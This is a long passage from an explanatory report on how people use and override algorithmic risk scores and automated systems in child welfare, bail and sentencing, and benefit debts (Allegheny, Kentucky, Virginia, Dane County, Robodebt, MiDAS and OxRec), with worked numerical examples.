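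Grimon and Mills measured harm with an index built from statewide hospital records. It combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, such as those for injuries or exposure to drugs. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had access to the score (p = 0.046). For comparison, it was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children removed to foster care during the trial than for other children. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from an average of 0.17 per child to 0.13, but this result was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.068).

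The improvement did not come from following the score. Teams investigated about 30% of referrals with or without it, and even with it they were hardly more likely to investigate children with high scores than those with low ones. There were good reasons for this, because a call about a family with a long history may not describe abuse in the legal sense, or the family may have been investigated only months earlier.

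Teams instead seem to have become better at choosing which children to investigate among those with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6% otherwise. Children whom the teams screened out also had fewer harm-related hospital visits later, although this difference was not quite statistically significant. In their notes, teams with the score more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills suggest that these teams didn't have to piece together the family's history and could give more attention to the new allegation.

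A tool can therefore help staff who often depart from its ranking, and an agency that treats every departure as algorithm aversion could discourage the judgement that makes the tool useful. But the trial did not test wrong scores, and the researchers could not rule out that seeing any score reminded teams to consider the family's history. If that was the main benefit, a moderately inaccurate score might have helped almost as much.

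The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The researchers registered the six hospital outcomes in advance but not the index that combines them. A simpler count of relevant hospital visits fell by 13%, but the statistical evidence for that drop was weaker (p = 0.100).

The results on race are even more tentative because only 170 children in the sample were Black. Among children with below-median scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely than others to face an investigation when the team had no score. This gap largely disappeared when the team had the score, but some groups in the comparison had as few as 23 children. Harm also appeared to fall more among disadvantaged groups, but the reductions in disparities were not statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant joint result, but Grimon and Mills withdrew it after tracing it to a problem with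 a command in their statistical software.

### Criticism of the Allegheny tool and the county's replies

Critics object that the tool predicts what the authorities will do rather than what will happen to the child. The county acknowledged the question in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). In 2024 it described the score as the estimated probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. A judge's order is a stricter test than an agency's decision to investigate, but it still follows from the agency's actions. Somewhat reassuringly, children with higher scores in the Colorado trial also had more hospital visits associated with maltreatment, but that trial used a different model, fitted to different records.

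The records the tool uses are another concern. Fogliato and colleagues note that the political scientist Virginia Eubanks warned in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality* that such tools could automate historical patterns of discrimination. Families who use public services leave more records, and *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* cites research arguing that excessive surveillance of families becomes built into the tool. In published replies, the county said it had invited Eubanks into the agency and that her account contained "numerous inaccuracies". It also disputed several points in an article on racial disparity in call screening.

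The county defends the tool partly by citing outside reviews. Its page about the tool cites an ethical analysis by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who considered the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. But the two analyses by Stapleton and colleagues show that a change in the data can reverse a comparison of accuracy.

Evidence is also still divided on how the tool affected racial disparities. Fogliato and colleagues found no change after its introduction. According to Grimon and Mills, an earlier version of *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026), by Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, found a decrease. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that developed the tool, so independent replication would be valuable.

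The Associated Press reported in *Child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* that the US Justice Department had been examining the tool after concerns that it could lead to discrimination against families with disabilities.

In 2026 the county still presents the tool on its website as part of its screening work, and says that the score supports professional judgement without replacing it. The county says a second version replaced the first in December 2018, with a new algorithm, different data sources and revised policies. All the evidence on how screeners handled wrong scores comes from the first version's first 17 months of use.

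## Judges who were given risk scores

American judges who receive risk scores make the final decision themselves, unlike screeners in Allegheny County, who needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a flagged referral. Judges often depart from the advice. Courts have often adopted the scores to put fewer people in jail without increasing crime, so researchers have studied how far judges follow the scores and whether following them more closely would help.

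### How a score becomes a recommendation

After an arrest, a judge sets the conditions for releasing the defendant before trial. The judge may accept a promise to return to court or demand money bail, and defendants who cannot pay stay in jail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, notes that judges decide in minutes and that detention before trial affects later outcomes, such as the likelihood of conviction.

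A pretrial risk score estimates the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest before trial. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 counties use, adds up points for nine risk factors. Its developers derived the points from a dataset of 750,000 observations.

These tools predict moderately well. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on artificial intelligence and judicial decisions, cites an analysis of six pretrial tools that found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a tool rates a randomly chosen defendant who went on to misbehave as riskier than a randomly chosen one who did not, and guessing would give 0.5.

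How much risk justifies bail is a choice about values that a probability alone can't settle. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that in Dane County, Wisconsin, a separate set of rules combined three PSA scores with other considerations to produce one recommendation. Two counties with different rules could therefore make opposite recommendations for the same defendant, even if the scores were the same.

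### Kentucky's lenient recommendations

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011 the state began requiring judges to consider the score and recommending that they not set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk.

The law professor Megan Stevenson studied the results in 2018. She found that the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, according to The Intercept (2020). Some of these defendants would probably have posted bail anyway, so the number of people leaving jail may have risen by less. By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial effect had disappeared as judges returned to their earlier habits.

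Albright used the same change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Kentucky calculated risk the same way before and after June 2011, and judges had already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases. She compared defendants just below the cut-off for high risk, who now received a lenient recommendation, with those just above it, who did not. After allowing for the judges who had previously ignored the score, she estimated that the recommendation alone made lenient bail 30–40% more common in these borderline cases.

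Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. The score gave judges no new information about these defendants, yet lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation instead of the judge. If she is right, judges can follow advice without believing that it improves their forecast, and asking them how much they trust the score would not reveal this effect.

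In work that began with a 2019 paper, Albright found that judges departed from the lenient advice more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. This fits selective adherence, although defendants with the same score may face different charges or differ in other ways that the judge can see. Identical recommendations can still widen a racial gap if judges apply them unevenly.

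### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders, the scores were meant to divert a large share of those at low risk from jail or prison. For sex offenders, the score could only raise the upper end of the recommended sentencing range. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) measured the effect of the scores by comparing offenders just above and just below a cut-off, who differed little except in the advice the judge received.

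Nonviolent offenders who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer. The scores clearly influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for diversion.

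Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing changes among offenders eligible for scoring with changes among those who were not. Incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not fall. Judges shifted prison and jail time from people with low scores to people with high scores, and there was no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

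Defendants' age partly explains the disappointing results. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long been lenient with young offenders because they consider them less culpable. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and their sentence length by 12%, both relative to older defendants. If judges had fully complied with the scores, these increases would have been 15 points and 53%.

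Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate one. Disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges in those courts also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Sentences for sex offenders fell overall, even though the tool could recommend only increases. Judges may have been more lenient because a low score protected them from political attack. Albright describes similar protection for judges in Kentucky, but Virginia had wanted longer sentences for this group.

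### Why overrides are hard to grade

When a judge detains a defendant whom the tool recommended releasing, nobody can learn whether he would have offended if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the outcome, or label, exists only for people whom judges released. If a judge releases someone against the tool's advice, a new arrest will expose the mistake. The court therefore learns of mistaken releases but almost never of mistaken detentions.

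Judges respond to things that the risk score leaves out, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. If those things predict behaviour, the detained defendants were more dangerous than their scores suggest. An analyst who assumes that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same score will therefore overstate how wasteful detention was.

When cases are assigned to judges at random, researchers can estimate what some detained defendants would have done if released. In a hypothetical example, two judges each receive 1,000 comparable defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 offend, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 100 offend. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the 200 additional releases led to 80 additional offenders, so about 40% of the defendants whom only the lenient judge would release would offend. The method cannot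 estimate how many of the 100 people whom even the lenient judge detains would offend.

Random assignment of scores solves a different part of the problem. Suppose a court shows the score for one random group of 1,000 defendants and hides it for another:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released and offended | 140 | 130 |
| Released and did not offend | 560 | 590 |
| Detained | 300 | 280 |

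Let U be the unknown number of people in each group who would offend if released. U is about the same in both groups because people were assigned to them at random. In the group whose scores were hidden, 1,000 − U people would not offend if released. The judge released 560 of them and needlessly detained the other 440 − U. In the group whose scores were shown, the judge needlessly detained 410 − U. Adding the mistaken releases gives 580 − U errors in the first group and 540 − U in the second. Showing the score therefore prevented 40 errors. U cancels out of the subtraction, so this result doesn't depend on knowing how any detained person would have behaved.

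The calculation counts a needless detention and a mistaken release as equally bad. It also assumes that showing the judge a score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County ran such an experiment over 30 months between 2017 and 2019. A court employee numbered cases as they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge saw the PSA. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and defence lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family and ties to the area.

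The trial covered 1,891 cases. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 70% of the time when the judge could see it. Seeing it did not significantly change the rate of mistaken releases or needlessly harsh decisions, and this result held across gender and race.

The 70% figure overstates the PSA's influence, because judges would often have made the same decision without seeing the recommendation. The null result does not rule out a modest benefit. The main outcomes occurred in close to 30% of cases, so if the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the difference between them was roughly four percentage points either way.

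Another limit is that the original analysis examined only one judge, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out. Another judge might have used the same scores better or worse. A second randomised trial of the PSA has since taken place in Utah, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses its data to compare judges alone, judges with the PSA and the PSA alone.

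*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, also examines what would have happened in Dane County if the PSA had made the decisions. This is harder to establish because the PSA alone did not set bail for any group of defendants. If the judge imposed cash bail on someone the PSA would have released, no one observed what that person would have done without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, according to the paper, the PSA alone would have made more errors than the judge, largely by recommending cash bail for people who did not need it. On this evidence, the judge's overrides did not make decisions worse. Some defendants can pay cash bail and avoid detention, so the trial tested bail decisions rather than time in jail.

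### Judges who override well and badly

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports results less favorable to judges. The study covered bail decisions in one US city from October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, and used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to deal with the missing outcomes. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

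Angelova and her colleagues collected case-report details that the algorithm had not used. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address does little to predict whether a defendant will misbehave. Both groups had more information than the algorithm, but they used different parts of it. The study covered only 62 judges, so the successful tenth was about six people.

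Closer public scrutiny did not improve judges' decisions to override the tool. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct before trial hardly changed. An agency that measured only agreement with the tool would have recorded the pre-election change as an improvement.

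### Wasted advice or other aims

Much of the case for following the algorithm more closely rests on a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the model could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9%. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people harshly when the charge was serious.

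Stevenson and Doleac think such studies may overestimate judges' errors. A judge who releases a high-risk 19-year-old may have forecast the risk correctly and decided that youth mattered more. Economists call this the omitted-payoff problem, because a comparison based only on crime leaves out the judge's other goals. In the published version of the Virginia study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) write that judges' departures suggest "alternative objectives". In their simulations, strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for young people.

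The objection is stronger for sentencing than for bail. Sentencing judges usually consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk, whereas the law required the judges in Kleinberg's data to consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest. Stevenson and Doleac reply that reluctance to jail the young probably influences bail decisions too. That may well explain the overrides, but it doesn't settle whether the law allows them.

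Neither account covers all overrides. Leniency towards the young looks like a deliberate aim, and legislators could write it into the recommendation if they agreed with it. Jailing people for an out-of-state address looks like a bad forecast. Harsher treatment of Black defendants with the same score is hard to defend as either, unless other facts about their cases explain it. How much good advice judges ignore also depends on the quality of the tool. A judge who should have deferred to Kleinberg's simulated model may have been right to override the PSA, which is a different tool.

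Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which the tools were associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and of reoffending (0.85). But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the randomised trial found no benefit.

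They also see no sign that judges rely too heavily on the tools, and argue that the declining influence of the scores in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias. The evidence does suggest that judges do not routinely defer to the scores. It is less informative about how they respond to wrong scores, because a judge can reject a good deal of sound advice and still accept a faulty score when nothing in the case file contradicts it. A 2012 study by Shawn Bushway and colleagues, cited by Albright, comes closer to testing this. It examined sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated, and found that errors in either direction changed the sentences judges imposed. Dutch judges may face the same risk, since their courts receive probation advice informed by OxRec, which miscalculated risk for seven years.

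## Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan, where software raised debts

In Australia and Michigan, government software generated findings that people owed money or had committed fraud, often before any official had looked at the file, whereas the judges and screeners in the earlier cases saw a score and then made a decision. Under the Robodebt scheme, Australia pursued supposed overpayments of social security benefits from about July 2015 to November 2019. Michigan used MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to accuse unemployed people of fraud, and ran it without human checks from October 2013 to August 2015.

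### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian law sets many benefits by a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office holds totals for longer periods, often a whole year. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment (Beach, 2026), the Department of Human Services spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period, a step called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the person had to explain the difference. Anyone who did not provide enough information received a debt. The department could deduct money from later benefits, take tax refunds or recover money from bank accounts.

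An invented example with simplified rules shows how this goes wrong. A benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 in that fortnight. A woman works from July to December, earning $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, and then loses her job. She claims the benefit for the 13 fortnights from January to June and truthfully reports no income. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

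| January to June | Using actual income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due in total | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

Her reports and the tax record are both accurate, but averaging creates a debt by moving half of her earnings into months when she had none. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It can also hide a real overpayment. If a man earns $0 and $200 in alternate fortnights but reports nothing, he receives $50 too much every second fortnight, yet his average of $100 produces no debt.

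Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed government data on the scheme, writes in Austaxpolicy that people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have stable earnings. Income averaging is a particular problem for students because the academic and tax years don't coincide. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* reports that he warned about averaging in 2017, while thinking that officials "can't possibly have done that".

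### The checks that Robodebt removed

Before Robodebt, the department also matched tax and benefit records, but it treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces part of the official inquiry's report, says the earlier manual reviews covered about 20,000 files a year. Compliance officers contacted the recipient, examined the file and used legal powers to get information from employers, according to another part of the report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia.

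Under Robodebt, the tax figure became the "primary source" of information about earnings, according to the inquiry, as quoted in Public Accountant's *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*. The department could raise a debt from this figure even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. The work of finding out what the person had earned in each fortnight remained, but the recipient now had to do it. An official could require an employer to produce wage records, but a former student might have to look for payslips from a café job several years earlier.

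The government presented the change as a way to improve "assessment processes" and recover more debt. It expected the budget package that included the change to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the new income matching. Manual checks had limited how many mismatches the department could pursue, so removing them looked like a large gain in efficiency. A count of debts raised would have supported that impression, because it would have included false debts that no one had yet successfully disputed.

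Staff involvement alone did not prevent averaging. Services Australia, the department's successor, lists a "manual intervention process" as the first of the scheme's several versions. The programme as a whole used averaging to calculate debts when differences remained unexplained.

### The legal advice and the ignored warnings

Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. According to the inquiry's account, which Beach quotes, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in late 2014 that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might therefore conflict with it. Policy staff warned that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong.

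In February 2015, the Department of Human Services told ministers that the proposal would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that officials should develop it and work on the necessary changes. By early March, the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. The inquiry concluded that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by failing to ask why the legal position had apparently reversed.

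Some staff also objected. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director in the compliance branch who expressed reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing. Other public servants felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service.

When people challenged their debts, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as the basis for a debt, but the department continued to use it for other recipients. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies bring important tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials and that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-instance rulings on social security.

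The Commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017. The government kept it for almost three more years. Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote in her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that she had found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

### Refunds, settlements and changes to the rules

In November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020, it decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging. According to Beach, the Commonwealth had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

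These figures count debts calculated by an unlawful method, and some of the 433,000 people may still have been overpaid. The court settlement has a separate category for people whose debts, when the department recalculated them from other evidence, were at least as large as the amount it had recovered. The use of averaging was unlawful for these people too, although they had been overpaid.

The first class action settlement, in 2021, was for about $112 million. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest for certain group members, including legal costs. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Two group members used them to seek an appeal, alleging that public officers knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

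The parties agreed a second settlement in 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The Commonwealth must pay up to $548.5 million on top of the first settlement: $475 million for compensation, $13.5 million for legal costs and $60 million for administration. Eligible people can take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 or have their losses assessed individually. The settlement also covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. It excludes people whose debts the department calculated from income details they supplied in answer to its letter. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for fixed payments.

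Because the parties settled, no trial tested the claim that officials knowingly or recklessly acted outside the law. Beach thought the claim was stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems were already apparent.

Since December 2020, Australia has also based benefit calculations on when an employer pays wages rather than when the person earns them. This makes payslips easier to use, but an annual total still doesn't show which fortnights the payments belong to.

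### How MiDAS inferred fraud

Michigan introduced MiDAS to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan (2024). Truthout's *AI algorithms intended to catch welfare fraud are punishing the poor instead* explains that the program looked for conflicts between claimants' reports and employer or government records. It treated these conflicts as fraud without distinguishing deception from mistakes, and some of its data was incomplete. A fraud finding could require a person to repay all the benefits they had received, plus a 400% penalty.

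Northern Express (2025) describes a MiDAS fraud finding against a claimant named Martin, who worked part-time while receiving benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she halved each payment to report her weekly income, while the employer reported her actual earnings for each week. For example, someone who earned $120 one week and $80 the next would report $100 for each. The total would be correct, but neither week would match the employer's record. MiDAS treated the mismatch as fraud without human review, and it took Martin a year and a half to clear her name.

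MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state first reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Some of these claimants may still have been overpaid by mistake.

The 93% figure applies only to cases that the computer decided alone. The number of people wrongly accused is less clear. The University of Michigan puts it at about 40,000. However, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives about 40,000 as the number of people involved in all of the roughly 50,000 cases under review, and the agency upheld many of those cases.

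### Michigan's cases with staff involvement

The agency also reviewed about 28,000 cases in which the computer had identified the supposed fraud but staff had some part in the decision. By May 2017 it had finished 14,454 of these reviews and reversed 6,872 of the findings, or 47.5%. This is much lower than the 93% for fully automated cases, so staff may have prevented some false accusations. But the agency had not assigned cases to the two groups at random, and those that reached staff may have differed in other ways.

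In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over three months and concluded that the person had worked in weeks for which they reported no wages. Someone who worked only in January could therefore appear to have worked in March as well. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Staff who followed it correctly would have reached the same false findings as the computer.

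Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency contacted the claimant and obtained new information. In 7.5%, relevant information had arrived after the original decision. A reviewer who looked only at the file when the flag first appeared could not have found either kind of information.

A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had reported correctly. Where the agency had averaged wages, it reversed the finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often hard to get. According to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), the agency's final results covered more than 62,000 cases. It had reversed about 44,000 and was refunding $20.8 million.

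The agency said it had stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 and that only trained staff now made these decisions. Some people involved in the process disputed this at the time. Michigan Public (2016) quotes John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, who said that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases". The share of flags that staff rejected would be useful evidence in this dispute.

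Claimants waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan. The state had already agreed to wide reforms in 2017. It later awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, Bridge Michigan reports. Human review may have reduced the number of false accusations, but it could not fix a rule that treated an average as evidence of when someone had worked.

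### Errors in turning law into code

A programmer can implement a specification perfectly and still produce unlawful decisions if the specification departs from the law. Let B(y) be the benefit due in a fortnight with income y. For n fortnights on benefit, the law requires

B(y₁) + B(y₂) + … + B(yₙ),

where each y is the income in that fortnight. Robodebt instead calculated n × B(ȳ), where ȳ is the average over the tax record's whole period. The two formulas agree if income never varies, so a test using a steady full-time worker would have found no fault. A test that checked only whether the software divided the annual total correctly would have passed for everyone.

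MiDAS had a different translation problem, because a charge of fraud depends partly on what a person knew or intended, and the program had only conflicting records. *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Gules-Guctas, 2023) makes the general point that a statistical correlation is not the same as legal responsibility for fraud.

Other benefit systems have made similar errors. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas examined the court records of 71 federal and state lawsuits over disability, unemployment and nutrition benefits in the United States. She found that systems departed from the law when flawed data, problematic design choices or inherent limits undermined the translation of legal requirements into code. These causes can overlap, as they did in MiDAS. Its incomplete records were flawed data, its quarterly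 averaging was a design choice, and the difficulty of judging intent from mismatched records is an inherent limit.

Court dockets show some of the errors in a benefit programme but can't be used to calculate its error rate, because people who pay a false debt without disputing it don't appear in them. People may also not recognise an error because each household sees only its own case, a problem that *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* (2024) notes with online tools that estimate eligibility. Gules-Guctas's earlier work found that claimants often received no explanation they could use and that administrative hearings were a poor place to question the system. Lawsuits have nevertheless exposed errors that formal audits missed.

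*Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens* (Young, Compton and colleagues, 2023) used US unemployment insurance data and found that automation improved accuracy in simpler programmes but could increase errors in more complex ones. A simple matching rule handles complications such as irregular earnings badly.

### Whether this was automation bias

The term "automation bias" poorly describes a debt that software raised and no official examined, because nobody in the agency chose to follow the output. It may apply to some of the Michigan cases that involved staff. But staff who relied on averaged wages were following the agency's own method, and it is unclear how far trust in the computer influenced them.

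Managers, lawyers and ministers could have stopped Robodebt, and several had evidence against it. Officials had read the 2014 advice, and the department kept losing tribunal cases over averaging. Their conduct partly resembles automation bias, because they let the software keep running despite information that its results had no legal basis. The accuracy of the tax office's totals may also have made the debts seem more reliable than they were.

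The Commission, however, gives more weight to deference to political aims. Senior officials knew that Morrison wanted savings and a tough approach to welfare, and pressure spread down through management. Deliberate concealment is a separate problem, because a person can hide a system's defect without trusting its output. Warning caseworkers about overreliance would not have addressed either the deference or the concealment.

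Adding a caseworker at the end might not have helped much either. The Loop's *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles* argues that human review may come too late if a system has already shifted the burden of proof. A Robodebt reviewer who accepted the rule that an unexplained difference was a debt would have approved the debt against the woman in the earlier example if she could not find her payslips. Law professor Michele Gilman argues that existing legal protections are also inadequate, because they developed to restrain human officials rather than systems this large and opaque.

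Many of the Royal Commission's recommendations therefore concern decisions made before a case reaches a caseworker. The Commission recommended that proposals to Cabinet state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on this, and that the Department of Social Services finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why it did not. It also recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit them. Outside experts with access to Robodebt's rules could have identified the averaging in 2015, even though the proposal to Cabinet had left it out.

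## OxRec, a Dutch probation tool that miscalculated risk for seven years

Robodebt's software followed the rule its designers had chosen, and the rule was wrong. With OxRec, a risk tool that the Dutch probation service adopted in 2018, the service's software did not follow the formula that researchers had published and tested. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security reported that the service had never applied OxRec correctly. Each time, probation officers saw a plausible percentage with no sign that it was wrong.

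### How OxRec calculates a risk

The Netherlands has three probation organisations, which advise prosecutors, courts and prisons about suspects and offenders, for example on whether treatment or a ban on visiting certain places would reduce the risk of a new offence. A probation officer works through a questionnaire on nine areas of the person's life, including housing, money, addiction and attitude, and then fills in OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool. In 2023 and 2024, officers used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year.

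OxRec has thirteen inputs:

- sex, age, marital status and education
- employment, income and a score for the neighbourhood
- length of detention, whether the offence was violent, and any earlier conviction for violence
- alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems.

From these it calculates the chance that the person will commit any new offence (general reoffending) or a violent one within one year and within two. It also assigns each kind of risk to a band:

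| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reoffending | Under 30% | 30–50% | Over 50% |
| Violent reoffending | Under 10% | 10–30% | Over 30% |

Fazel, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison*, built the model from the records of 37,100 people released from Swedish prisons. They used Cox regression, a method that estimates how strongly each characteristic raises or lowers the rate at which people reoffend. Each characteristic gets a weight, and a person's weights add up to a score, L. The Dutch version turns the score into a probability with a formula of this form:

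risk = 1 − S^exp(kL)

S is the share of people with a score of zero who do not reoffend within the period, and k is a multiplier that strengthens or weakens all the weights together.

The Dutch version needed its own S and k because the original overestimated Dutch reoffending. Over two years, 44% of released Dutch prisoners reoffended, compared with 59% of the Swedish ones. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (2019) reports a test of the tool on 9,072 people released from Dutch prisons and 6,329 people on probation. The research team, which included the tool's developers, kept the Swedish weights but recalibrated the formula separately for the two groups because people on probation reoffended less often. The Dutch tool therefore has one formula for detained people and another, which gives lower risks, for everyone else.

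Even with the correct formulas, OxRec makes many mistakes. The AUC for violent reoffending was 0.68 in the Dutch data, compared with about 0.75 in Sweden. In the Dutch validation study, 68% of the released prisoners who did not commit a new violent offence within two years had scored above the 10% line, in the medium or high band. Only 6% had scored above the 30% line.

### Three faults in the software

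The Inspectorate examined the service's program code, its version history and the software's design documents. It found three faults that had been there since 2018:

- The program had swapped the formulas for detained and non-detained people. Detained people therefore got a risk that was too low, and non-detained people one that was too high.
- The program treated people detained for less than six months as non-detained.
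- In the calculation for general reoffending, the weight for drug misuse was 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made the risk too low for people who misused drugs.

This example shows how these faults could change a person's band. A man has just spent 14 months in prison and misuses drugs. His other answers add up to zero, so L is simply the drug weight. The two drug weights below are real. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses invented values of 1 for k and, for S, 0.65 for detained people and 0.70 for non-detained people.

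With the right formula and the right drug weight, his risk of general reoffending is

1 − 0.65^exp(0.571) = 1 − 0.65^1.770 = 53%.

The faulty software uses the other formula and the lower weight:

1 − 0.70^exp(0.512) = 1 − 0.70^1.669 = 45%.

His band falls from high to medium. Most of the difference comes from the swap, since the right formula with the wrong drug weight would give 51%. The swap raises the estimate for a man who was never detained, does not misuse drugs and has a score of −0.1. His risk should be 28%, which is low, but the software gives 32%, which is medium.

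### How repairing one fault could activate another

The six-month fault did no harm as long as the formulas were swapped. The program wrongly classed a man who had spent four months in prison as non-detained, but the swap then gave him the formula for detained people, which was the right one. If a programmer had repaired only the swap, he would have received the wrong formula:

| | Correct formula | Formula used with both faults | Formula used after repairing only the swap |
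|---|---|---|---|
| Detained six months or more | Detained | Non-detained | Detained |
| Detained under six months | Detained | Detained | Non-detained |
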